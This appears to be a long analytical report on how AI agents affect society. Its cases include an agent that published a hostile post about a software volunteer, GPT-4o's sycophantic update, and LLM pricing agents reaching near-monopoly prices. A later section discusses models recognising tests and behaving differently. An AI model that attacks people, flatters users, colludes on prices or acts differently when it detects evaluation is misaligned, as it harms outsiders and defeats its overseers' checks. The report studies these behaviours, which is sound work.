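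The attack soon affected people who had never heard of the agent. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took its side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after it within two hours of the story spreading. On the Friday afternoon, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations Shambaugh had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content can become part of a lasting public record. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, explained that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the original. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and its editor later apologised. The other reporter, Kyle Orland, had to explain publicly that he had always followed the site's rules.

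Without the attack there would have been no article, so the damage to Orland is an indirect effect of what the agent did. But Edwards could have made the same mistake with any story he wrote that day, so it would be unfair to blame the agent or its operator for all of the harm. The longer a chain of effects gets, the more it depends on what other people do.

### Training on approval

MJ Rathbun was one agent with one operator, but when a company changes a model that it offers to everyone, the same unplanned behaviour appears in many conversations at once. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According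 to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

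Two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted total.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, before any change | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30%, after either change alone | 7.1 | 6.9 |
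| 40%, after both changes | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A team that tested each change separately would see the frank reply rank higher both times. The two changes together push the weight past one third, which reverses the ranking.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests of behaviour generally had good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but this was less reassuring than it seemed because OpenAI had just trained the model on users' approval. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but had no measurement to support this. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

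OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. The fuller account adds that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that OpenAI had not focused on this use.

Users who gave pleasing answers a thumbs-up unknowingly helped shape what the model told strangers. If the model then fed a stranger's anger at his sister, she was harmed too. The experiments on flattery and apologies make such harm to people outside the conversation plausible, but OpenAI's reports contain no estimate of how often it happened, and the update was live for only a few days. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, points to people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced and notes that this pattern predated the update. The rollback therefore removed the excess flattery but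 not the model's tendency to flatter.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

A pricing program can reach an unwelcome result by learning only from its own profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simple programs compete in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, had no prior information about the market and had no instructions to cooperate.

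Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. It kept a table with 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price it might charge after each pair of previous prices. Every estimate stood for the long-run profit from that choice. After each round, the program updated the estimate it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next round)

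The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ, here 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. At first the programs chose prices at random. Over time they experimented less and more often picked the price with the highest estimate.

Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that each maximized their own profit in a single round would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. The programs usually settled on prices between these two. Across the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs gained on average 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition.

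Undercutting did not pay because the other program had learned to retaliate. If both charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 a round under the study's demand formula. A program that cuts its price to 1.58 earns about 0.35 in that round, but then its rival cuts too, both charge roughly 1.55, and the first program earns only 0.25. Prices climb back over the next few rounds, too late to make up the loss. In the study's tests, forced price cuts of this kind were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory and so could not retaliate, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

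At a price of 1.78, buyers pay about a fifth more than they would at 1.47, though nobody at either firm has chosen to overcharge them. In 2020 the programs' slowness was still a practical reason not to worry much. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which could take years in a real shop, although prices began to rise much earlier.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds with the instruction to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and a 2026 version of the paper finds the same with GPT-5.2. Some agents' instructions ended with a reminder not to undermine profitability, while others' mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The agents reminded about profitability charged more and earned close to what a monopoly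 would. When asked, they also said that lower prices sell more, so they did not lack the information given to the other agents. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without suspecting that the wording would affect the prices her customers pay.

Fish and colleagues also traced part of the cause. The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, and in some of these they warned against price wars. When the researchers took an agent back to an earlier round, replaced its notes with such a warning and let it continue, it set substantially higher prices. The same method could show whether the assistant's remark in its log that an apology might seem impersonal influenced what it did. Researchers would change the remark and run the assistant again.

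Real competitors will often use different models, which makes the outcome hard to predict. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four sellers using cheap models with little or no reasoning. When all four used the same model, Claude sellers gained 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers gained none, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which hurts both buyers and sellers. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, kept more of the monopoly profit than the single-model markets they combined. Yet Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets because the others priced slightly below it.

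AI agents that set prices do not always keep them high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents care less about future profit than others, because an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting its rivals now. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that prices depend heavily on how sellers set up the model. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents worked from summaries of past results and chose a spread of prices for 25 rounds at a time. When they competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level. These agents also undercut slower learning programs.

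Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. Lee cites a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Lee also cites work by Brown and MacKay, who found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, all sellers' prices rise, so customers can pay more even at shops that don't use it.

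### What a careful person could have foreseen

If foreseeing something means expecting it specifically enough to act on it, then in every case people could have foreseen part of what happened, but rarely the whole chain of events.

| Case | What people could have known beforehand | What was much harder to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness emails | The same project's agents had recently sent about 300 unsolicited emails | That readers would blame Anthropic |
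| Attack on Shambaugh | The agent had orders not to back down and a blog that nobody checked | Invented quotations in Ars Technica |
| GPT-4o update | Staff had discussed sycophancy, and some testers felt uneasy | That changes which passed separately would fail together |
| Pricing programs | Legal scholars had warned of the danger before 2020 | That a few words in the instructions would raise prices |

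The emails are the clearest case because there was a precedent. A month before Christmas, the project's blog had described its Claude agents emailing charities and games journalists. Most of those emails contained errors, and most went to addresses the agents had made up, so many real people never received them. Binksmith later admitted that he should probably have added the rule at that point. He had not expected such a hostile reception, and he still thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. He could have foreseen the emails from experience, but to foresee the anger he would have had to ask how a well-known programmer would feel about being thanked by a machine.

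Shambaugh's case had no such precedent, but even without predicting this particular attack, the operator could have seen that an agent with strong opinions and an unchecked blog might publish something unfair about a real person. Reading each post before it went online would probably have prevented it. At OpenAI the warning was vaguer. The company could not tell from "slightly off" what to repair, but the comment would have justified a delay while someone found out what the testers had noticed.

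One view is that these were mainly failures of the people who ran the machines. Willison argues that agents will obviously make mistakes, so the fault lies in letting them contact strangers without human review. He wants a human to decide whether to take up a stranger's time. This view fits the emails and, if Shambaugh's account is right, the attack on him. MJ Rathbun posted a comment disputing its operator's responsibility, arguing in part that the operator gave guidance only after the attack. That is a poor defence, since critics object precisely to the lack of earlier guidance.

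Developers share the blame with the operator because they made some of the choices that led to the attack. Shambaugh points out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when someone asks for it on their websites, but his attacker's model did not refuse. OpenClaw's standard file already contained instructions for agents to have opinions and an invitation to rewrite the file. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

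The pricing experiments fit this view least well. Telling software to maximise long-run profit is an ordinary instruction, and the high prices appear only once a rival's software responds, so neither owner can see the problem by looking at her own shop. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice whom Fish and colleagues quote, has told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That gives firms a reason to test their software against likely rivals before they use it. A regulator who reads only the instructions could miss the problem too, so Bichler and colleagues advise competition authorities to examine how each seller has set up its model, including what information the model receives and how often it changes its price.

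## Why does the lack of precedent make the effects harder to foresee?

Adam Binksmith could have foreseen the kindness emails because the same agents had sent similar ones a month earlier. Most new uses of agents have no such precedent, meaning no record of similar actors doing similar things from which to estimate the results. The argument that this makes their social effects hard to foresee has three premises and a conclusion:

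1. People predict the social effects of an action mainly from what happened in similar cases.
2. The actors in those cases were human.
3. Machines differ from humans in ways that helped determine how those cases turned out.
4. The old record is therefore a weak guide to what machines will bring about.

Premise 1 is mostly true. A forecaster can sometimes make a prediction from incentives alone, but in the driving experiments, calculations from the payoffs were right about the end of turn-taking and wrong about its return. Without earlier cases to check against, a forecaster cannot tell which of two equally plausible calculations is correct.

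Premise 2 is too strong, since programs were trading, bidding in auctions and editing Wikipedia long before anyone had a personal agent. Premise 3 requires that the old outcomes depended on something machines lack. A list of differences doesn't establish this, because some differences are irrelevant. For example, a machine has no fingerprints, but that doesn't affect how people respond to a dinner invitation.

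### Spam, a new colleague or a mass medium?

Even a forecaster with plenty of past cases has to decide which are similar enough to count, and the ones she chooses are called the reference class. Suppose a residents' association sets up an agent to write to all 2,000 households in its district, answer their replies and find volunteers to check on elderly neighbours during heatwaves. The agent fits at least three reference classes, and each leads to a different prediction of how the neighbours will treat one another.

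| Reference class | Why it fits | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | The agent sends messages that nobody requested, at almost no cost | Most people ignore it, some are annoyed, and genuine notes from neighbours get less attention |
| A new colleague | It answers questions and works with the same volunteers for months | After an awkward start, people learn what it does well and correct its mistakes |
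| A mass medium | One source reaches every household in the same week | Few people reply, but neighbours have a topic in common and some check on each other without signing up |

The first and last rows contain opposite predictions about whether neighbours will pay each other more attention or less. More data on spam would not show which is right, because it would improve the estimate for spam without showing whether the agent should be classed with spam. The kindness emails were also hard to classify. They were thank-you notes delivered as bulk mail, and the angriest recipients reacted to the way they were delivered.

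Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects versions of the rival definitions of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, although it is usually considered a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. If he is right, the association cannot avoid the problem by calling its forecast a personal judgement. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for systems that make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools are more helpful to a company with millions of conversations to study than to an association trying an agent for the first time.

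It also helps to ask which property makes two cases alike. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, criticise loose comparisons of AI with the printing press or electricity, and recommend naming the activity that a technology enters, the principle by which it works there and the mechanism behind it. The telegraph, for example, let newspapers report events sooner, but in commodity markets it helped to create modern speculation. The association might use this method to compare the first letter with spam when predicting how people will take it, and the agent with a new colleague when predicting how the volunteers will get on with it by the third month. It would still have to judge how much weight to give each comparison.

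### Safeguards that machines weaken

Several ordinary limits keep the damage small when people treat each other badly or clumsily. Records of past behaviour seldom mention these limits, even though they affected the outcomes.

Effort is the simplest safeguard. A letter takes time to write, so people write few of them, and the recipient can take a letter as a sign that the sender cared. When another message takes almost no effort, a sender can send many, and the recipient can no longer take one as a sign of care. Delay is also a safeguard, because it gives an angry person time to calm down and a friend time to intervene. The AI agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on a volunteer before its operator had read it.

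Reputation restrains people who expect to meet again. An agent may have no reputation to protect, because its operator can close its account and open another under a new name. Its developer usually has a reputation to protect but may have had no say in what the agent did, just as Anthropic had no say in the kindness emails.

Differences between people offer another kind of protection. If a thousand people ask their own friends whether to confront a difficult brother, their friends will make different mistakes, but copies of one model may all make the same one. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic simulation in which navigation services could increase travel time and emissions once enough drivers used them.

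The last safeguard is a shared upbringing, which teaches people what a hesitation or a blunt reply tends to mean and so helps them read each other's intentions. People apply the same knowledge to machines. In experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, people returned favours to computers and were as polite to them as to other people, but also applied gender and racial stereotypes to them. A model's warm tone is weaker evidence of goodwill than a neighbour's, because the model's tone comes from its training and instructions.

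These safeguards also prevent good things. The effort of writing keeps people from contacting a lonely neighbour, and pride keeps them from apologising first. An agent could help with both, so removing a safeguard makes the past a poorer guide to benefits as well as harms.

Machines are in some ways easier to study than people. Pedreschi and colleagues note that AI recommendation systems leave a lasting record of what they suggested and what people then chose. Researchers can also return a model to an earlier point and run it again with one sentence changed, as they did with the pricing agents' notes, but they can't rerun a human event such as a family quarrel.

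### When people adjust to the newcomer

A forecast from old data assumes that people will go on responding as they did before. A new policy tends to break that assumption, as the economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People's decisions depend on what they expect, and their expectations depend on how the government behaves, so a change of policy alters the patterns economists would use to predict its effects. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

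One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had inferred that a government could have more jobs by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, however, higher prices raise output only when they surprise people, because a seller cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising or only the price of his own goods. In simplified form:

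output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above its trend, and in a year with no inflation it is 1% below. Data from many such years show a dependable link between inflation and output, but the link depends on inflation differing from what people expect. If the government holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to its trend.

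Apologies may work similarly. Suppose courteous apologies have usually ended quarrels, partly because courtesy showed effort. If assistants make every apology courteous, recipients will stop taking courtesy as a sign of effort, and the old success rate will no longer apply. A developer who correctly understood the effects of thousands of human apologies could still mispredict the effect of one its assistant wrote.

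Some forecasting is still possible under Lucas's critique. He thought people usually adapt slowly, so short-term forecasts can be good even when long-term ones are worthless. He also expected people's responses to be more predictable when they understood the new rules. He concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." By the same reasoning, people's reactions to an agent should be easier to predict if it follows published, stable rules than if its developer changes its behaviour every few weeks without explanation.

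Machine learning has its own version of the problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, like the forecasts in Merton's last category. A bank that expects an applicant to default, for example, may charge her a high interest rate and so make default more likely. The usual theory judges a model by its average error on a fixed distribution of cases, D. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model:

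PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case with its outcome, ℓ for the model's error on that case, E for the average, and PR for the performative risk. The term D(θ) means that the cases depend on which model is in use. Before release, a developer has data only from a period with no model or an older one, and so cannot calculate this average.

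The paper's biased-coin example also applies to an assistant that tells users how likely an old friend is to answer a message. In this invented case, without a forecast, 70% of friends who were recently in touch would answer, and 30% of the others would. The assistant learns these rates and tells users. Users then write more warmly when the forecast is good and half-heartedly when it is bad. For every 5 percentage points by which the forecast differs from 50%, the true rate moves 1 point in the same direction. The developer periodically retrains the assistant on the latest replies.

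| Share of friends who answer | Recently in touch | Out of touch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 70% | 30% |
| After its release | 74% | 26% |
| After one retraining | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| After many retrainings | 75% | 25% |

By the end, the forecasts are exactly right, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. Checking the assistant's accuracy would reveal no problem, even though out-of-touch friends now send one-sixth fewer replies than they would have. Close friends' reply rate rises by the same number of percentage points as out-of-touch friends' rate falls. Minimising the performative risk would widen the gap further. The forecasts that do so are about 83% for close friends and 17% for out-of-touch friends. These are exaggerated, but they push the true rates to about 77% and 23%, which are easier to predict. The formula counts only prediction errors, so it leaves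 out lost friendships.

New data can make a model less accurate. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which a program sent officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers found more crime where they were, and their reports led the program to send them to the same places again. The resulting map of crime no longer resembled the historical one.

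Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model changes people's behaviour only a little. They also assume that the same model always produces the same response, no matter when it is released. That is doubtful for a new kind of actor, since people may react differently to their tenth agent than to their first. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes some algorithms that try to anticipate the shift a model will cause. Using them requires some idea of how people respond, which a developer without precedents lacks.

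### What 3,000 clean tests can show

A developer can build its own record by testing an agent before release, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported operations without a single death. They recommend the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n cases has a rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

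To see why, let p be the probability of an incident in one test. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests with no incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 incidents. This is an upper limit, and the true number might be zero. Muse's estimated 2.5 million daily users would reach 10 million uses in four days if each made one request a day. To lower the limit to 10 incidents in 10 million uses, the developer would need 3 million tests with no incident.

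The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 60 of the 3,000 tests involve a user who has recently lost a relative, the limit for such users is 3/60, or 5%.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone would notice an incident. For medical trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A developer testing for social effects may not have good answers to these questions. If its reviewers notice only one incident in four, the limit rises to 0.4%, or 40,000 incidents. And if every test ends when the agent sends its message, the tests can't reveal a friendship that cools over the following months, so the rule gives no limit for that effect.

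Tests of a language model need varied wording as well as many trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could alter the estimated chance of a harmful reply. Repeating one request three thousand times therefore shows little about how the model will reply when users phrase it differently.

Models can also recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of conventional tests and of real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the tests in every category and mistook only 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions will have no consequences,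 so the resulting error can go either way. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost nothing.

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more lifelike by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. Even a million such conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The users were also responding to the old model, the difficulty that D(θ) describes. This seems to have mattered fairly little between successive GPT-5 models, since the largest forecasting errors came mostly from flaws in the simulated environment rather than changes in what users wrote. An earlier version of a product is therefore a useful precedent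 for the next one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a model gains very different abilities, such as writing to people who have never used it.

### How new are machine actors?

Some researchers think this line of argument starts from the wrong picture of AI. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the idea that large models are intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, all of which changed how people dealt with one another. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, place AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution" whose earlier shocks gave rise to the modern social sciences. On this view, forecasters have overlooked centuries of relevant evidence.

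Language models train on human writing, so much of what they do has a human precedent, which supports part of this case. MJ Rathbun's post was the kind of thing people often write in internet quarrels, though it was new for a machine to do it. Even the simple pricing programs, which were not trained on human writing, learned to punish price cuts, as human cartels have long done. Machines that face the same incentives as people may rediscover the same tactics.

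But machines can go beyond the human record. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) held that large language models could imitate and summarise but not innovate, a judgement that later models have made out of date. The Go program AlphaGo had already found something new with "Move 37", which by its own estimate a human player had a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) traces the move to games that AlphaGo played against itself, not to imitation of people. Language models now also learn partly by trial and error, so they start from human tactics but are not necessarily limited to them.

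The conclusion in step 4 is therefore too broad. Human history is a fair guide to much of what machines will try and how people will first react, but a poor one to how often and how fast machines will intervene and how people will adjust once they expect it. Earlier bots, corporations and mass media provide some of the missing evidence.

Earlier bots are the closest precedent. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a cryptocurrency marketplace where a bot's purchases prompted a wave of buying by traders, and experiments in which trading algorithms made people trade more rationally and reduced price bubbles. But these bots could not ask for a favour or comfort anyone after a quarrel, so we can learn little from them about how people respond to a machine that can.

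Corporations are a partial precedent, since they are not people but can pursue a goal for decades. A sales target can lead to harm that no employee wanted, and courts have developed ways to hold the company responsible. But a corporation acts through people, any one of whom may object, resign or talk to a journalist. A model can also refuse, but its copies will tend to refuse or comply together.

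Newspapers, radio and television show what can happen when one source reaches a large audience at once. How far those lessons carry over depends on a distinction Qadri and colleagues draw between consequences that a technology's mechanism makes possible and those that depend on human choices. The printing press made it possible to produce thousands of identical texts, but splitting the Catholic Church also took translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers. The history of print is thus a better guide to what a machine makes possible than to what people will do with it, although Qadri and colleagues accept that the line between the two is open to dispute.

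Mass media also differ from agents in being public. Anyone can buy a newspaper, compare it with another and write to the editor. An agent working for the residents' association could send each of the 2,000 households a different private letter, and two neighbours who received contradictory ones would find out only if they compared them.

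## When does a small influence spread through a population?

A letter from the residents' association might persuade one household to look in on an elderly neighbour and have no further effect. Or the people next door might notice and do the same, followed by the people next door to them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how two almost identical groups can differ in this way. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does, because only then do the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to strikes, voting and leaving a party.

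### One bot and a hundred neighbours

Suppose 100 neighbours can sign a public petition for a lower speed limit, and each checks the list once a day. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many names must be on the list before they sign. The person with threshold 0 signs on the first day, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until everyone has signed. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 needed two names instead. The first person would still sign, but nobody would follow, because everyone else needs to see at least two names.

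The next case adds a bot that has already signed when the list opens and whose signature the neighbours count like any other. The table shows how many of the 100 people eventually sign.

| Thresholds | Without the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, … 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for everybody | 0 | 100 |

The first two groups are Granovetter's. In the first, everyone would have signed without the bot. In the second, the bot and the first signer make two names, so both people with threshold 2 sign, and then everyone else does. The bot could delete its signature after the second day without stopping the spread, because by then three people have signed and the next person needs only three.

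Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition. Everybody joins only if, for every number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group,

number of people with a threshold of L or less > L

In the second group this fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. A bot that always signs adds one to the left-hand side, so it can close a gap of one person but not the gap of two in the third group. In the fourth group, which Macy and Evtushenko also describe, the neighbours badly want the lower limit but nobody is willing to sign first. The bot's signature would lead them to act on a wish they already had.

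A survey could not tell the first two groups apart beforehand, since their average thresholds are 49.50 and 49.51. They would also look alike afterwards, because in both a bot signs and then a hundred people do. An observer who credited the bot with those signatures would be right only about the second group. In the first group, the bot still halves the time they take, from 100 days to 50. If the petition closed after 60 days, that group would provide 60 human signatures without the bot and 100 with it.

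Real people do not keep to exact thresholds, and this makes the bot less important. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, the chance that a person takes part is

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is her threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, a person with threshold 2 who sees one signature has about a 45% chance of signing. The second group would therefore soon get past its gap without a bot, much as occasional random moves freed stuck groups in the colour game. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found. A single bot is thus less likely to be decisive in a real neighbourhood than in the table, though it could still make things happen sooner.

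### Why a chain stops, grows or reverses

Some influence needs no threshold. Suppose each person who acts prompts r others to act, on average, and a bot does the same. As long as r is below 1, the bot leads to this many human acts in total:

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total is 1, and the influence soon dies out. If r is 0.9, the total is 9. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 acts, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A machine that makes people slightly more responsive to one another therefore has the largest effect in groups already close to a chain reaction.

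How far a machine's influence spreads also depends on its position in the network. One contact can be enough to pass on a disease, so a single link between distant towns helps it spread. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that long links can also speed the spread of behaviour that people usually adopt only after two friends have, as long as people sometimes act sooner. If everyone always waited for two friends, one distant acquaintance would not be enough, and close-knit circles should spread the behaviour better. A machine also needs people's attention to have any influence. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the research firm Graphika found three China-linked groups of accounts on X that drew attention mostly from their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway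 the US midterm elections*.

Copies of one model can have a larger effect than the same number of independent people because they tend to act together. If ten copies will each sign a petition once it has five names, they contribute nothing at first, but the fifth signature brings the total to 15. That could carry the petition past a point where it would otherwise have stalled. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how groups of language-model agents reach agreement by following the majority, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, mentions two later preprints in which the same tendency could lead models to adopt wrong answers. Ten copies could therefore all support an early mistake at once.

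A machine can also reduce participation if it puts people off. In the first group, all 100 neighbours would sign without any help. But if the two most willing people, with thresholds 0 and 1, refuse to take part because they dislike seeing a bot on the list, the bot's name is the only one there. Everybody else needs to see at least two names, so nobody signs. Withdrawals can also set off further withdrawals, because each person who leaves lowers the number that the others see.

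### Agents that follow the crowd

News reports in November 2026 said that even a small share of AI agents could amplify the spread of ideas. The reports were based on a paper by Feng, Hitz, Mariani and colleagues (2025), which *npj Complexity* published on 6 November 2026. The paper combines measurements of how language models choose with a simulation of what would happen if they joined a social network.

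Feng and colleagues gave five language models two sets of questions that earlier researchers had put to people. One set asked about supporting energy policies and had usable answers from 277 people. The other asked about switching to a messaging app and had answers from 284 people. The questions varied how many others already supported the policy or used the app, to measure the threshold at which a respondent would do the same. The models generally had lower thresholds than the people.

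Feng and colleagues observed the spread only in simulation. They ran 155,520 simulations on 18 friendship networks of American school pupils, giving agents a growing share of the positions in each network. The behaviour spread further as that share grew, and even a fairly small share could lead to more adopters than in a network made up only of people.

The measurements make it plausible that some models are easy to sway, at least on a questionnaire. An agent acting for a user may behave differently, because it must also follow the user's instructions. The simulation also requires assuming that people respond to an agent's choice as they would to a friend's, because participants in the original studies answered questions about other people. The friendships were fixed, so pupils could not drop an agent they found annoying. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных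 сетях* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, rightly points out that the researchers did not put bots into real communities.

If the result holds outside the simulation, agents with low thresholds would help spread any behaviour that was already spreading, good or bad, such as switching to a safer messaging app or repeating a false rumour.

### Bots among activists and programmers

Two studies of real communities tracked ties between people after bots arrived, and their results suggest opposite effects. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) examined Twitter during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. It mapped who reposted whom among 92,078 accounts at the core of the conversation on 7–8 June, when the protests peaked. It then compared these ties with ties between the same accounts on 1–2 September, using 1–2 May as a pre-protest baseline.

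The researchers measured cohesion in two ways. For each of 3,291 individuals, they calculated what share of the possible pairs among that person's human contacts were connected. Someone with four contacts has six possible pairs, so three connected pairs give a score of 0.5. For each of 642 small communities, they calculated what share of all possible ties between human members existed. On both measures, greater contact with bots in June was associated with a larger loss of cohesion by September.

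The result for individuals is fragile. About 90% of the association disappears once the model controls for how connected a person's contacts had been in May, and the rest is statistically significant in only some versions of the model. Li and colleagues also conclude that the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement. Their individual data support this, and in the same model, more bot contact was associated with tighter networks for everyone else. But the difference between supporters and others is not significant for communities, or for individuals when the September data include only posts about the movement.

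The association for communities is more robust. It remains after the adjustments and under stricter definitions of a bot, though those definitions roughly halve it. The models also explain less than a tenth of the variation between communities.

Even a robust association could have another cause. Suppose a hashtag brings thirty strangers together for a weekend, and the crowd attracts bots. By September the strangers have lost touch, as they would have done without the bots. Adjusting for ties in May does not rule this out, because the strangers had not met by then. Some of the accounts labelled as bots may also have been people, since an organiser who posts all day can look automated. Li and colleagues labelled between 42% and 55% of accounts as bots, depending on the cut-off. If some of these were organisers, part of the apparent exposure to bots would be closeness to organisers. Li and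 colleagues suggest that bots made human conversation less rewarding, but their models include no measure of what the bots posted.

In *When Bots Join the Team*, Shi and Gong (2026) found a more welcome pattern. They followed 2,991 software projects on GitHub from two years before to two years after each adopted its first regular bot, a simple program that might, for instance, propose updates to outdated components. One prediction was that bots might remove the shared chores through which people get to know each other. The rival prediction was that they might give a project a reliable member around whom people could organise their work.

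The evidence fit the second prediction better. Shi and Gong counted "conflict cascades", in which contributors repeatedly overwrite lines that someone else has recently changed. The rate per active contributor per month fell from 0.642 in the year before adoption to 0.229 in the year after. A score for how regularly the same people worked on a project, excluding bots, rose from 0.224 to 0.400. In the month of adoption, conflict fell by 18%.

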